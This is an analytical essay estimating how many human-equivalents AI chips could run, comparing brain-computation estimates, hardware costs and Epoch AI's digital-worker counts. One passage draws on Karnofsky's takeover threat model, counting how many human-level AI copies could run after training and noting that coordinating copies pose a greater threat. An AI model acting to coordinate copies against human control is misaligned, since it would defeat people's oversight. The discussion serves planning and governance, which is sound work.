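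Simulations of networks with as many neurons as a human brain now exist. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe their own, which they call a performance record, and two earlier large simulations:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million, in detail | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer |
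| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion, simplified | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer |

More detail makes each neuron far more expensive. The mouse simulation has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as CerebroSim, yet Fugaku worked on it at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly a third of LineShine's 2.4 × 10^16. (This is only a rough comparison, because the two simulations may run at different speeds relative to a real brain.)

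The supercomputer ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but this doesn't establish how much computation the brain requires. The figure would be the computation needed to run the simulated brain at normal speed only if the simulation kept pace with a real brain, and Feng and colleagues don't state that it did. Their model also can't do what a brain does. Scans determine how strongly its regions connect, but the program generates the individual synapses at random, and their strengths never change, so the model can't learn.

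Random synapses take less memory to simulate because the program can recreate each one from a formula when it needs it. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of the usual amount. Izhikevich did something similar in an earlier simulation, because storing all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. But if the simulated brain had learned anything, the program would have to store what it had learned.

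CerebroSim was limited by memory access and communication between processors, not by arithmetic. Each of LineShine's nodes can do 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the 18,432 nodes could in theory do 2.2 × 10^18. The simulation used about 1 per cent of that. Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic but requires data from scattered places in memory. The messages between processors averaged 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

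Faster chips alone wouldn't produce a copy of a working human mind, because a shortage of data is an even bigger obstacle. Nobody has recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so researchers couldn't properly check an emulation if they had one.

### Ten bits a second

The lowest number that people quote about the brain measures the information in human behaviour rather than the brain's computation. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2024) estimates that behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Other skilled activities give similar results, although our senses take in about a billion bits a second.

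This is a measure of output. It counts how many possibilities a person's actions choose between, and leaves out the work of choosing well. In a typical chess position with 35 legal moves, a move carries at most log₂(35) ≈ 5 bits. If Deep Blue spent three minutes on one, it examined

200 million × 180 = 36 billion

positions to produce those 5 bits. Its output was about 0.03 bits a second, hundreds of times less than a typist's, and a computer ten times as powerful would have found better moves without producing any more bits. So the result doesn't mean that a slow computer could match a person. It is more relevant to how quickly people can give instructions to machines or tell them what they have noticed.

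### Which estimates disagree

The table includes the main estimates based on synapses and neurons as well as those from the other methods:

| Method | Estimate in FLOP/s | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse count, Byrnes | At most 10^14 | Matching a brilliant scientist's abilities by any method |
| Synapse count, Cannell | 10^14 to 10^15 | Running a network like the brain's |
| Synapse count, Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | Matching the brain's abilities in a roughly brain-like way |
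| Synapse count, Bostrom (1998) | 2.5 × 10^17 | The same, with a much higher firing rate |
| Synapse count with fast learning, Dalrymple | 10^17 | Matching a brain that learns as it works |
| Networks that imitate single neurons | 3 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^21 | Predicting when each neuron fires |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | Matching everything that neurons compute |
| Retina, Moravec | 10^14, or 10^12 to 10^15 with other scalings | Detecting edges and movement, scaled up |
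| Retina, neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | Predicting the retina's spikes, scaled up |
| Image recognition, Carlsmith | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Recognising objects, scaled up |
| Narrow AI programs, Drexler | Less than 10^15 | Doing the brain's jobs by any method |
| Energy limit | 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second | The most bits the brain could erase |
| Traffic, AI Impacts | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | A supercomputer with the brain's traffic |
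| Emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 | Copying the brain at three levels of detail |
| Zheng and Meister | 10 bits a second | Information in a person's behaviour |

Carlsmith, Dalrymple, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagree about how much computation happens inside a neuron and its synapses. Experiments on living neurons, such as the one Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed, could narrow that disagreement.

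The two kinds of retina estimate partly measure the same thing, since both start from the same tissue. Some of the difference between them exists because Moravec left out some of the retina's functions, and a more complete list would reduce it. The rest exists because predicting every spike is harder than finding edges.

Byrnes and Drexler can be right even if the brain does far more than 10^15 operations a second, because they allow an AI to use methods that need less computation than the brain's. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures don't contradict them, because those figures describe the work of a computer that imitates the brain's physics. Two of the figures exceed the energy limit for a brain that erases bits on 20 watts, which is possible because the computer can use more power than the brain.

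The estimates to use when converting computing power into human equivalents are those for matching the brain's abilities. Most are between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the traffic method reuses the synapse count and the comparisons by task rely on guesses about the rest of the brain. A reasonable middle value is 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives the data centre 100,000 brain-equivalents. The low end of the range gives 10 million, and the high end gives 1,000.

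## What one human-equivalent costs in chips

At the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year. An H100 running at full speed at 16 bits does about the same number, so it is one brain-equivalent. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the chip is a hundred brain-equivalents, and at 10^17, one brain-equivalent takes a hundred chips. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $40,000 in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation could affect the economy. The chips for one brain-equivalent therefore cost $400 at 10^13 FLOP/s, $40,000 at 10^15 and $4 million at 10^17.

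### From brains to full-time workers

These figures assume that the chip never waits for data, that the work needs 16-bit numbers and that people think for a living 24 hours a day. The table corrects each assumption in turn, and each row includes the corrections above it:

| Workers per H100 | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running flat out at 16 bits | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
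| Running at a third of its peak | 33 | 0.33 | 0.0033 |
| Using 8-bit arithmetic | 67 | 0.67 | 0.0067 |
| Compared with people who work 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours | 290 | 2.9 | 0.029 |
| Yearly cost of chips and electricity per worker | $45 | $4,500 | $450,000 |

For the last row, I assume that 30 per cent of the chips fail each year, a rate Epoch AI takes from the failure records of the Titan supercomputer. Replacing them costs an average of $12,000 a year per H100. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses an electricity price of 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. At that price, running a 700-watt H100 costs another $1,200 a year. These figures exclude buildings, cooling and networks.

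The gain from 8-bit arithmetic is real only if 8 bits are enough. They probably are for storing the strength of a synapse, but newer chips also offer 4-bit arithmetic. The B200, a successor to the H100, has a peak rate of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 64 bits and 1.8 × 10^16 at 4 bits with sparsity, so the same chip could count as 0.04 human-equivalents or 18. Shiller points out that operations on shorter numbers are less useful.

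The correction for working hours makes sense only if there is work for the chips at night. It also treats sleep as lost time, though sleep may help people learn. Someone counting brains rather than employees should leave the correction out.

Together, the three corrections multiply the result by about 2.9. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000, so the choice of estimate affects the result far more than how well the chips run.

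### Storing as much as a brain

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the brain's synapses at one byte each takes 1,250 to 12,500 chips, although a single chip could do the brain's arithmetic.

The speed at which chips read memory is less of a problem. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second. If each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and each signal requires reading one byte, a brain-like network reads 10^13 to 10^15 bytes a second, which takes 3 to 300 chips. In practice it would take more, because chips read long blocks of data much faster than scattered single bytes.

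So one brain-equivalent could be 1, 300 or 12,500 H100s, depending on whether we count operations, memory-reading speed or storage. Newer chips improve these at different rates. According to Sharma, Nvidia's R200 reads memory at about 22 terabytes a second, compared with about 8 for the B200, but it isn't clearly better in operations per joule.

An AI may need far less storage than a brain. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, stores more facts than any person does, though its 405 billion parameters are hundreds or thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. Unlike people, who each need their own synapses, copies of a model can also share one set of parameters.

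### Why the first copy is expensive

At 8 bits per parameter, Llama 3 405B takes up 405 gigabytes, so it needs six H100s before it can write a single word. Reading all the parameters takes the six chips

405 ÷ (6 × 3,350) = 0.02 seconds,

so one copy writes about 50 tokens a second. The arithmetic for this uses only about a third of 1 per cent of what the chips can do.

The owner can use the rest for other copies. Each time the chips read the parameters, they have time to advance up to about 295 texts by one token, as with the smaller model in the first section. The first copy needs six chips and the next 294 need none:

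| Copies | H100s | H100s per copy | Price of chips per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | $240,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6 | $24,000 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.06 | $2,400 |
| 295 | 6 | 0.02 | $800 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.024 | $960 |

This is why a company with many customers can run a large model much more cheaply than a person with a private copy. If each customer uses the model for ten minutes a day, keeping 295 texts in progress around the clock takes 295 × 144 ≈ 42,000 customers, even if their use is spread evenly over the day.

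The table leaves out the memory that each text needs. For each token in a text, Llama 3 405B stores two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 126 layers, which takes about 258 kilobytes at 8 bits per number. The parameters leave 75 gigabytes free on the six chips, enough for 295 texts of only about 1,000 tokens each. An engineer-level copy that keeps 100,000 tokens of code and notes in its context needs 26 gigabytes, so the six chips could run only two such copies at once.

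A larger group of chips can run more copies per chip, because it still needs only one set of parameters. A group of 64 H100s has 5,120 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 180 such copies, or 0.35 chips for each. That is far less than six chips, but 17 times the best case in the table. Newer models often store less per token, which reduces the gap.

Sharing also depends on the copies keeping identical parameters. If each copy learned on the job by changing its parameters, as a person's synapses change, every copy would need its own 405 gigabytes, and the thousandth would cost as much as the first. The owner could avoid most of this cost by storing only each copy's small changes to a common set of parameters, or by having the copies keep written notes.

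### Three models that count human-equivalents

Recent work that converts computing power into people uses very different exchange rates:

| Source | What one unit represents | FLOP/s per unit | H100s per unit, at their 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller | A whole human brain | 10^15 | 1 |
| Shiller | The parts of the brain most involved in thinking | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| Shiller | A small language model, Llama 2 7B | 1.4 × 10^12 | 0.0014 |
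| Sharma | A human brain | 10^16 | 10 |
| *GATE* | A worker at the easiest tasks to automate | 3 × 10^7 | 0.00000003 |
| *GATE* | A worker at the hardest tasks | 3 × 10^16 | About 30 |

A report by Shiller, of the research group Rethink Priorities, estimates how many "digital minds" could exist in the coming decades. These are AI systems with outward traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. One of the report's two methods multiplies the world's AI computing power by a guess at the share that will run digital minds, then divides by the computing power one mind needs.

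For the whole brain Shiller uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, but suggests that a mind may need only a tenth of that or less. The cerebellum contains a large share of the brain's neurons and contributes little to the traits in question, and people born with only one hemisphere can live normal lives. Shiller thinks today's language models are a better guide still, because future AI probably won't copy the brain. The benchmark there is the computation a model needs to process 100 tokens, which counts as one second of a mind. (The figure for Llama 3 405B, 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, seems to be ten times too high. At two operations per parameter, 100 tokens take 2 × 405 billion × 100 ≈ 8 × 10^13.)

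The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2030, 0.01 per cent of the world's AI computing power could run about 62,000 minds the size of a human brain, or 44 million the size of Llama 2 7B. The share of computing power is also uncertain. Shiller considers anything from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and admits that the ends of this range aren't particularly principled.

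Sharma estimates how much thinking a civilisation's energy supply could support, assuming the brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s. At the paper's figure of 10^12 operations per joule, one brain-equivalent needs 10,000 watts. All the energy that people use, if it went to AI chips, would support about 2 billion brain-equivalents, a quarter of the number of people alive. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the same energy would support 20 billion.

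Sharma also estimates that the AI share of the world's data centres in 2024 was equivalent to between 180,000 and 1.1 million brains. Sharma later says that the Earth already supplies tens of millions of brain-equivalents, but the paper's figures yield only about 11 million, even with the lowest brain estimate and the highest AI share. Sharma calls the unit a yardstick, not a claim about minds, and counts only operations, not storage. The paper puts the brain's storage at 10^15 bytes. Holding that much data would take 12,500 H100s, which would draw almost 9 megawatts, nearly 900 times the 10,000 watts used in the calculation.

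In *GATE*, the number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing power running that task divided by the amount one worker needs. Epoch AI bases its estimate for the easiest task on a program that reads printed characters, which needs about a million operations per character, or about 10^15 operations a year at 20 characters a second. For the hardest tasks, Epoch AI starts from Carlsmith's brain estimate, about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, and raises it to 10^24 because the brain is so efficient that an AI will probably need more. It treats both estimates as uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction.

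One H100 is therefore equivalent to about 30 million workers at the easiest task and a thirtieth of a worker at the hardest. With Epoch AI's default values, the computing power required grows smoothly between them, and one chip equals about 1,000 workers at a task halfway up the scale. I find this more useful than a single exchange rate because it reflects how much less computing power some human work takes to automate. But the top of the scale still depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the adjustment for the brain's efficiency is a guess.

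In the model, the computing power a digital worker needs also depends on training. If the best AI has had only a tenth of the training a task requires, it can still do the task by using 100 times as much computing power while it works. By default, Epoch AI limits this multiplier to 100,000.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers what happens just after someone trains the first human-level AI, which he supposes will be around 2036. This AI can do more or less any intellectual task a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes vastly more computation than running it, and once training ends, the owner of the computers can use them to run copies of the AI.

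The first section's figures were 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy. At those figures, the amount of computation used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that this is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He regards it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and research how to use chips more efficiently.

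The argument depends on the developer still having access to the computers. A company that rented them and spent its whole budget on training would have to raise more money, though investors would presumably be eager to provide it. Doing 10^30 operations in a year would take about 32 million H100s running at full capacity, which would cost $1.3 trillion at $40,000 each.

The ratio of training computation to running computation is much smaller for today's models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running takes about two. The computation used to train a model is therefore enough to generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, whatever the model's size. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same computation could generate about 47 trillion. At Shiller's 100 tokens a second for each mind, that would run about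 15,000 copies for a year.

Sharma puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The number of copies that could run for a year on that much computation depends on what each one needs:

| Computation used in training | 10^14 FLOP/s per copy | 10^15 FLOP/s per copy | 10^16 FLOP/s per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP, as Karnofsky assumed | 317 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
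| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Sharma estimates for 2026 | 95,000 | 9,500 | 950 |

If human-level AI arrives after a training run of roughly today's size, the computing power used for that run would support about as many copies as a large company has employees, rather than as many as a large country has people.

The first human-level AI may also need an unusually large amount of computing power to run. Developers can make up for less training by letting a model think for longer, and they will probably reach human level that way before they can do enough training to make the extra thinking unnecessary. Epoch AI assumes by default that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs a hundred times as much to run for the same performance. With that trade, Karnofsky's AI would take 10^29 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP/s to run, and the number of copies would fall by a factor of 1,000, to 317,000.

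But training runs now use only a small part of the world's AI chips. In *GATE*, the computation available for running AI in 2025 is 10^28 FLOP, which is 200 times the largest training run at the time and enough to run about 3 million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each. Karnofsky's conclusion that human-level AIs could quickly become very numerous is still plausible, but the reason is that chip fleets are large and growing fast. The copies would also have to compete with other uses of those chips.

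### A legal limit on operations per second

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, has proposed a law that limits computing speed directly. The *Appendixes* (Aguirre, 2025) to the essay *Keep the Future Human* describe a ban on training any model with more than 10^27 FLOP or running one at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove their systems were safe. Chips in fast-connected clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working.

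Aguirre uses computation, which inspectors can measure, as a rough stand-in for capability. The appendixes don't derive either limit from an estimate of the brain, but we can convert the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s ourselves. It is exactly the speed of the imaginary data centre with 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, so it equals between 1,000 and 10 million brain-equivalents, or a tenth of one brain on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's highest estimate. At 8 bits the same building could run at twice the limit, so the law would have to specify which precision counts.

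It would also have to say what counts as one AI. Aguirre's definition counts every computation that could have changed a given output, and divides the computation needed for each new output by the time it takes. If 100,000 copies work on unrelated tasks, none affects another's output, so each copy's rate is tiny, but if they read one another's work, their computation counts together. Aguirre also gives a shortcut, using the total speed of the cluster running the model, which counts the unrelated copies together too.

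The full definition seems better suited to the danger Karnofsky describes, because a hundred thousand copies are a much greater threat if they coordinate. But it requires inspectors to know which copies exchange information, while the shortcut only requires them to count chips.

### Chips without the right software

The main objection to all these conversions is that a chip that does as many operations as a brain can't match a person without suitable software. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first machine to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s, which is one brain-equivalent by the middle estimate. It was very good at simulating nuclear weapons, but it had no software that could do an office assistant's job.

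In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one expensive gaming computer of 2023 could run an AI as capable as von Neumann at human speed. Even this optimistic estimate assumes that somebody already knows how to build such an AI and has spent a few years making it more efficient. A reader could accept the estimate and still think that discovery is a century away.

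Better software would also let each chip do the work of more people, but nobody knows how many more. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software improvements could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, based on how much more efficient training could become. Epoch AI's range for the total possible gain is a factor of 50 to 10^8. Even a 50-fold gain would change the number of workers per chip more than the corrections for utilisation, precision and working hours combined.

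The conversion gives the number of people a fleet of chips could match if the software were as good as the brain's. This is useful for planning before such software exists. Once a developer has an AI that can do a job, the developer can measure how much computing power the AI uses to do it and no longer needs an estimate of the brain's computing power.

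## Counting AI workers by the work they turn out

For work an AI can already do, we can divide the amount its owner's chips turn out in a day by the amount one person turns out in a day. The result is the number of digital workers, each doing as much as one person.

### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made this calculation for Epoch AI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They measured work in tokens and used GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model.

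They estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. The first starts from the hardware. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which at 8 bits and full speed would do

480,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day.

Chips that run language models reach only about 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, so Epoch AI used a figure of 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion operations to write a token, so at that rate the chips could write roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

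The second way starts from what customers used. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message was 4,000 tokens long, and other companies' software added a quarter as much again, the total was

4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day.

Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

The harder step is to work out how many tokens a person's day of work is worth. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as one of GPT-5's, so Denain and his colleagues also looked at software tasks that METR had timed people on. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. The choice changes the answer a lot:

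| What a day's work is based on | Tokens per day's work | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 79 million |
| METR's tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's overall median estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The article's summary gives "tens of millions", which is above the median but within the interval. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

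The 7 million figure for 2025 means that if OpenAI had used all of its chips for running models on tasks that GPT-5 could do, it would have taken about that many people to keep up. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because GPT-5 couldn't do everything they do.

Anyone who repeats the calculation with newer statistics has to check which tokens they include. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens are text they have already seen. Suppose an agent works in 100 steps, writes 500 tokens at each, and rereads everything it has written before each new step. It writes 50,000 tokens and reads

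500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) ≈ 2.5 million.

Counting every token it processes would make this agent look about 50 times as productive as counting only what it writes.

### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

The most recent count, Jason Li's October 2026 report for Epoch AI, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, uses a different method, which Li and Bye (2026) explain in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li therefore took projected shipments of this memory for 2025 to 2027, calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips they could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. An agent here is one continuous session of a model.

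Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each agent puts in the hours of 4.2 employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also gives figures for two particular models:

| Model | Agents at once | Full-time employees with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
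| The most capable models, full range | 33 to 171 million | 140 to 720 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 to 60 million | 130 to 250 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the lowest figure exceeds their total hours. But Li's count measures hours, while the 2025 count measures output. In Li's count, an agent equals 4.2 employees whether it spends all night on something a person could do in ten minutes or finishes a week's work in that time. The figures also assume that every chip runs agents, although companies will need some chips for training and research.

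The number of agents a chip can run depends on the model and on how fast each agent has to work. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, measures it by setting a minimum speed, such as 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second, and finding how many agents a system can run at that speed or faster. In the first results, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an older H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At 57.5 agents per chip, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300s. Each GB300 could run only one or two copies of Claude Fable 5.

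Li also assumes that future chips will run today's models. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If that continues, the chips of 2027 could run many more agents as able as today's, though the chips' owners might prefer to run better ones.

### How two earlier forecasts look now

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that by about 2027 AI companies could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers working day and night. He expected the companies' chips to write about a trillion tokens an hour and assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 170 million people, which he rounded to 200 million. He then set aside half the chips for experiments, which left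 100 million.

Both inputs now look far too low. All the chips in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, could together write about 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, an efficient Chinese model, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an archive of Epoch AI's posts. That is 72 trillion tokens an hour, 72 times what Aschenbrenner expected. But if Kimi K2.6 uses as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, an hour of human work takes 17 to 170 times as many tokens as he assumed. The errors roughly cancel. With half the chips set aside again, the result is

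36 trillion ÷ (100,000 to 1 million) = 36 to 360 million workers.

So 100 million was a good forecast of quantity. But Aschenbrenner was counting AIs that could replace AI researchers, and Kimi K2.6 can't do that. The models that come closest cost much more to run.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects fewer but much faster copies. By the end of 2027, it projects that the leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Together, they would do as much thinking as 50 million people working around the clock, or 210 million working full-time.

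A million copies now seems roughly achievable. If the leading company had a fifth of the world's chips, 6 per cent of its share would be 1.2 per cent of the total, enough for 360,000 to 720,000 copies of Claude Fable 5 on Li's figures. Running them at fifty times human speed, which the forecast puts at 500 words or about 670 tokens a second, is further off. Artificial Analysis bases its speed targets on services that customers can already buy, and its fastest target for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 180 tokens a second. Its planned targets for a much smaller model go up to 2,000, so the hardware can reach the forecast speed if the model is small enough. In the forecast, better algorithms allow a superintelligent model to run that fast. The AI Futures Project has since explained that 2027 was its most likely year for AGI when it published the scenario, and that its median dates were somewhat later.

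### What an hour of human work costs

Another way to count is by price. If AI can do an hour of human work for $10, a company that spends $1,000 on AI gets the equivalent of 100 hours of human work. Epoch AI estimated the price of an hour's debugging at $1 to $10 for GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

The price rises steeply when tasks get close to the limit of what a model can do. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart from 2025 to calculate what several models cost per hour of the human work they replaced:

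| Worker and task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4, where more spending stops helping much | $13 |
| GPT-5, tasks that take a person 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5, tasks that take a person 2 hours | $120 |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 |
| o3, tasks that take a person 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 |

A 45-minute task therefore cost about $10 with GPT-5, and a two-hour task cost $240. The longer task took less than three times as long but cost 24 times as much, and the model still failed at it about half the time. Ord suspects that METR's cost estimates for OpenAI's models were several times too high, and AI has become much cheaper since. Even so, the hardest tasks a given model can do cost far more per hour than the easy ones.

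METR (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which hiring people becomes better value than paying for the agent. It tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that each 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. The agents tried to beat a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that METR could confirm. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but none of the agents had an expenditure horizon above about $3,000, or 20 hours of an engineer's pay.

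METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly gets the ones it can reach, but running it again doesn't help with those higher up. So the first $3,000 spent on an agent might replace 20 hours of human work, and the next $3,000 much less. METR's estimates of human effort are rough, experiments made up most of the agents' costs, and better models have appeared since July 2026. But for this kind of work, dividing a large AI budget by a fixed hourly price would overstate the number of workers.

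This matters when interpreting what AI companies spend on their own research. The median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz, and more than $600 by mid-August, as Fortune (2026) also reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, gives a figure of $2,400 a day at list prices. At GPT-5's rates in Ord's table, $2,400 would buy 185 hours of short tasks or 20 hours of long ones. The median researcher might have the equivalent of 23 assistants working eight-hour days on short tasks, or two and a half on long ones.

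OpenAI also counted hours directly, and in mid-August its agents logged 3.14 workdays for every eight-hour shift a human researcher worked. Tunguz asks whether the gain is just an AI working 24 hours a day while a person works eight, which would account for a factor of three. As with Li's agents, the hours don't measure how much work got done.

Li and Bye use prices to check whether anybody would pay for so many agents. If a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If this estimate refers to Claude Fable 5, whose range also spans a factor of two, an hour of an agent's time comes to about $50. Leading AI companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually, so many of the agents might have no work. However, Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*,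 finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

### The same chips counted in brains

OpenAI's chips in 2025 did about 10^25 operations a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 a second. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, this is about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI describes that as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 60 times 116,000. The gap shrinks again if both counts use an eight-hour day, because a brain that works for a third of the day needs a third of the computation:

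| Basis of the count | FLOP/s per worker, while working | Eight-hour workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, at the speed of human thought | 4 × 10^12 | 79 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low end | 1.4 × 10^13 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high end | 1.4 × 10^14 | 2.4 million |
| Epoch AI's median | 5 × 10^13 | 7 million |
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^13 | 35 million |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^15 | 350,000 |
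| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^17 | 3,500 |

With the middle brain estimate, the two counts differ by a factor of 20 because GPT-5 did an hour of human work with about a twentieth of a brain's estimated computation in an hour. One reason is probably that a brain also sees, moves a body and keeps learning, none of which a model needs to debug a program. Another is that the comparison includes only tasks GPT-5 could do. On a task it couldn't do with any amount of computation, the number of digital workers would be zero, while the number of brains would still be 116,000.

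The computation per hour of work also varies greatly between tasks that a model can do. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would use, if the person's thinking time is converted into tokens. In Ord's figures, each hour of a two-hour software task cost nine times as much as each hour of a 45-minute one, so it took roughly nine times as much computation. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that one AI worker produces as much code and as many documents as 10 to 100 people, but is no faster than a person at clicking through ordinary desktop software. In a test on such software, the best agent in March 2026 succeeded about as often as people did (72.7 per cent against 72.4), but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

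More chips of the same kind raise both counts by the same proportion. If half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 ran GPT-5, they would amount to roughly 12 million digital workers or 200,000 brains working around the clock. But newer chips can raise the counts by different proportions. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Anybody counting brains would have missed almost half of that growth, because agents also depend on memory and the connections between chips.

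### Half a job is not half a worker

The main weakness of counting digital workers is that most jobs consist of many tasks, and the ones AI can't do may hold up the rest. Epoch AI compares its 7 million digital workers with the staff of the leading AI labs, about 10,000 people. Suppose AI can do a certain share of the work in each of these people's jobs, and the staff spend all their time on the remainder:

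| Share of each job that AI can do | Most that the labs could turn out | Digital workers they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The work of 20,000 people | 10,000 |
| 65% | The work of 29,000 people | 19,000 |
| 90% | The work of 100,000 people | 90,000 |
| 99% | The work of 1 million people | 990,000 |
| 100% | The work of about 7 million people | 7 million |

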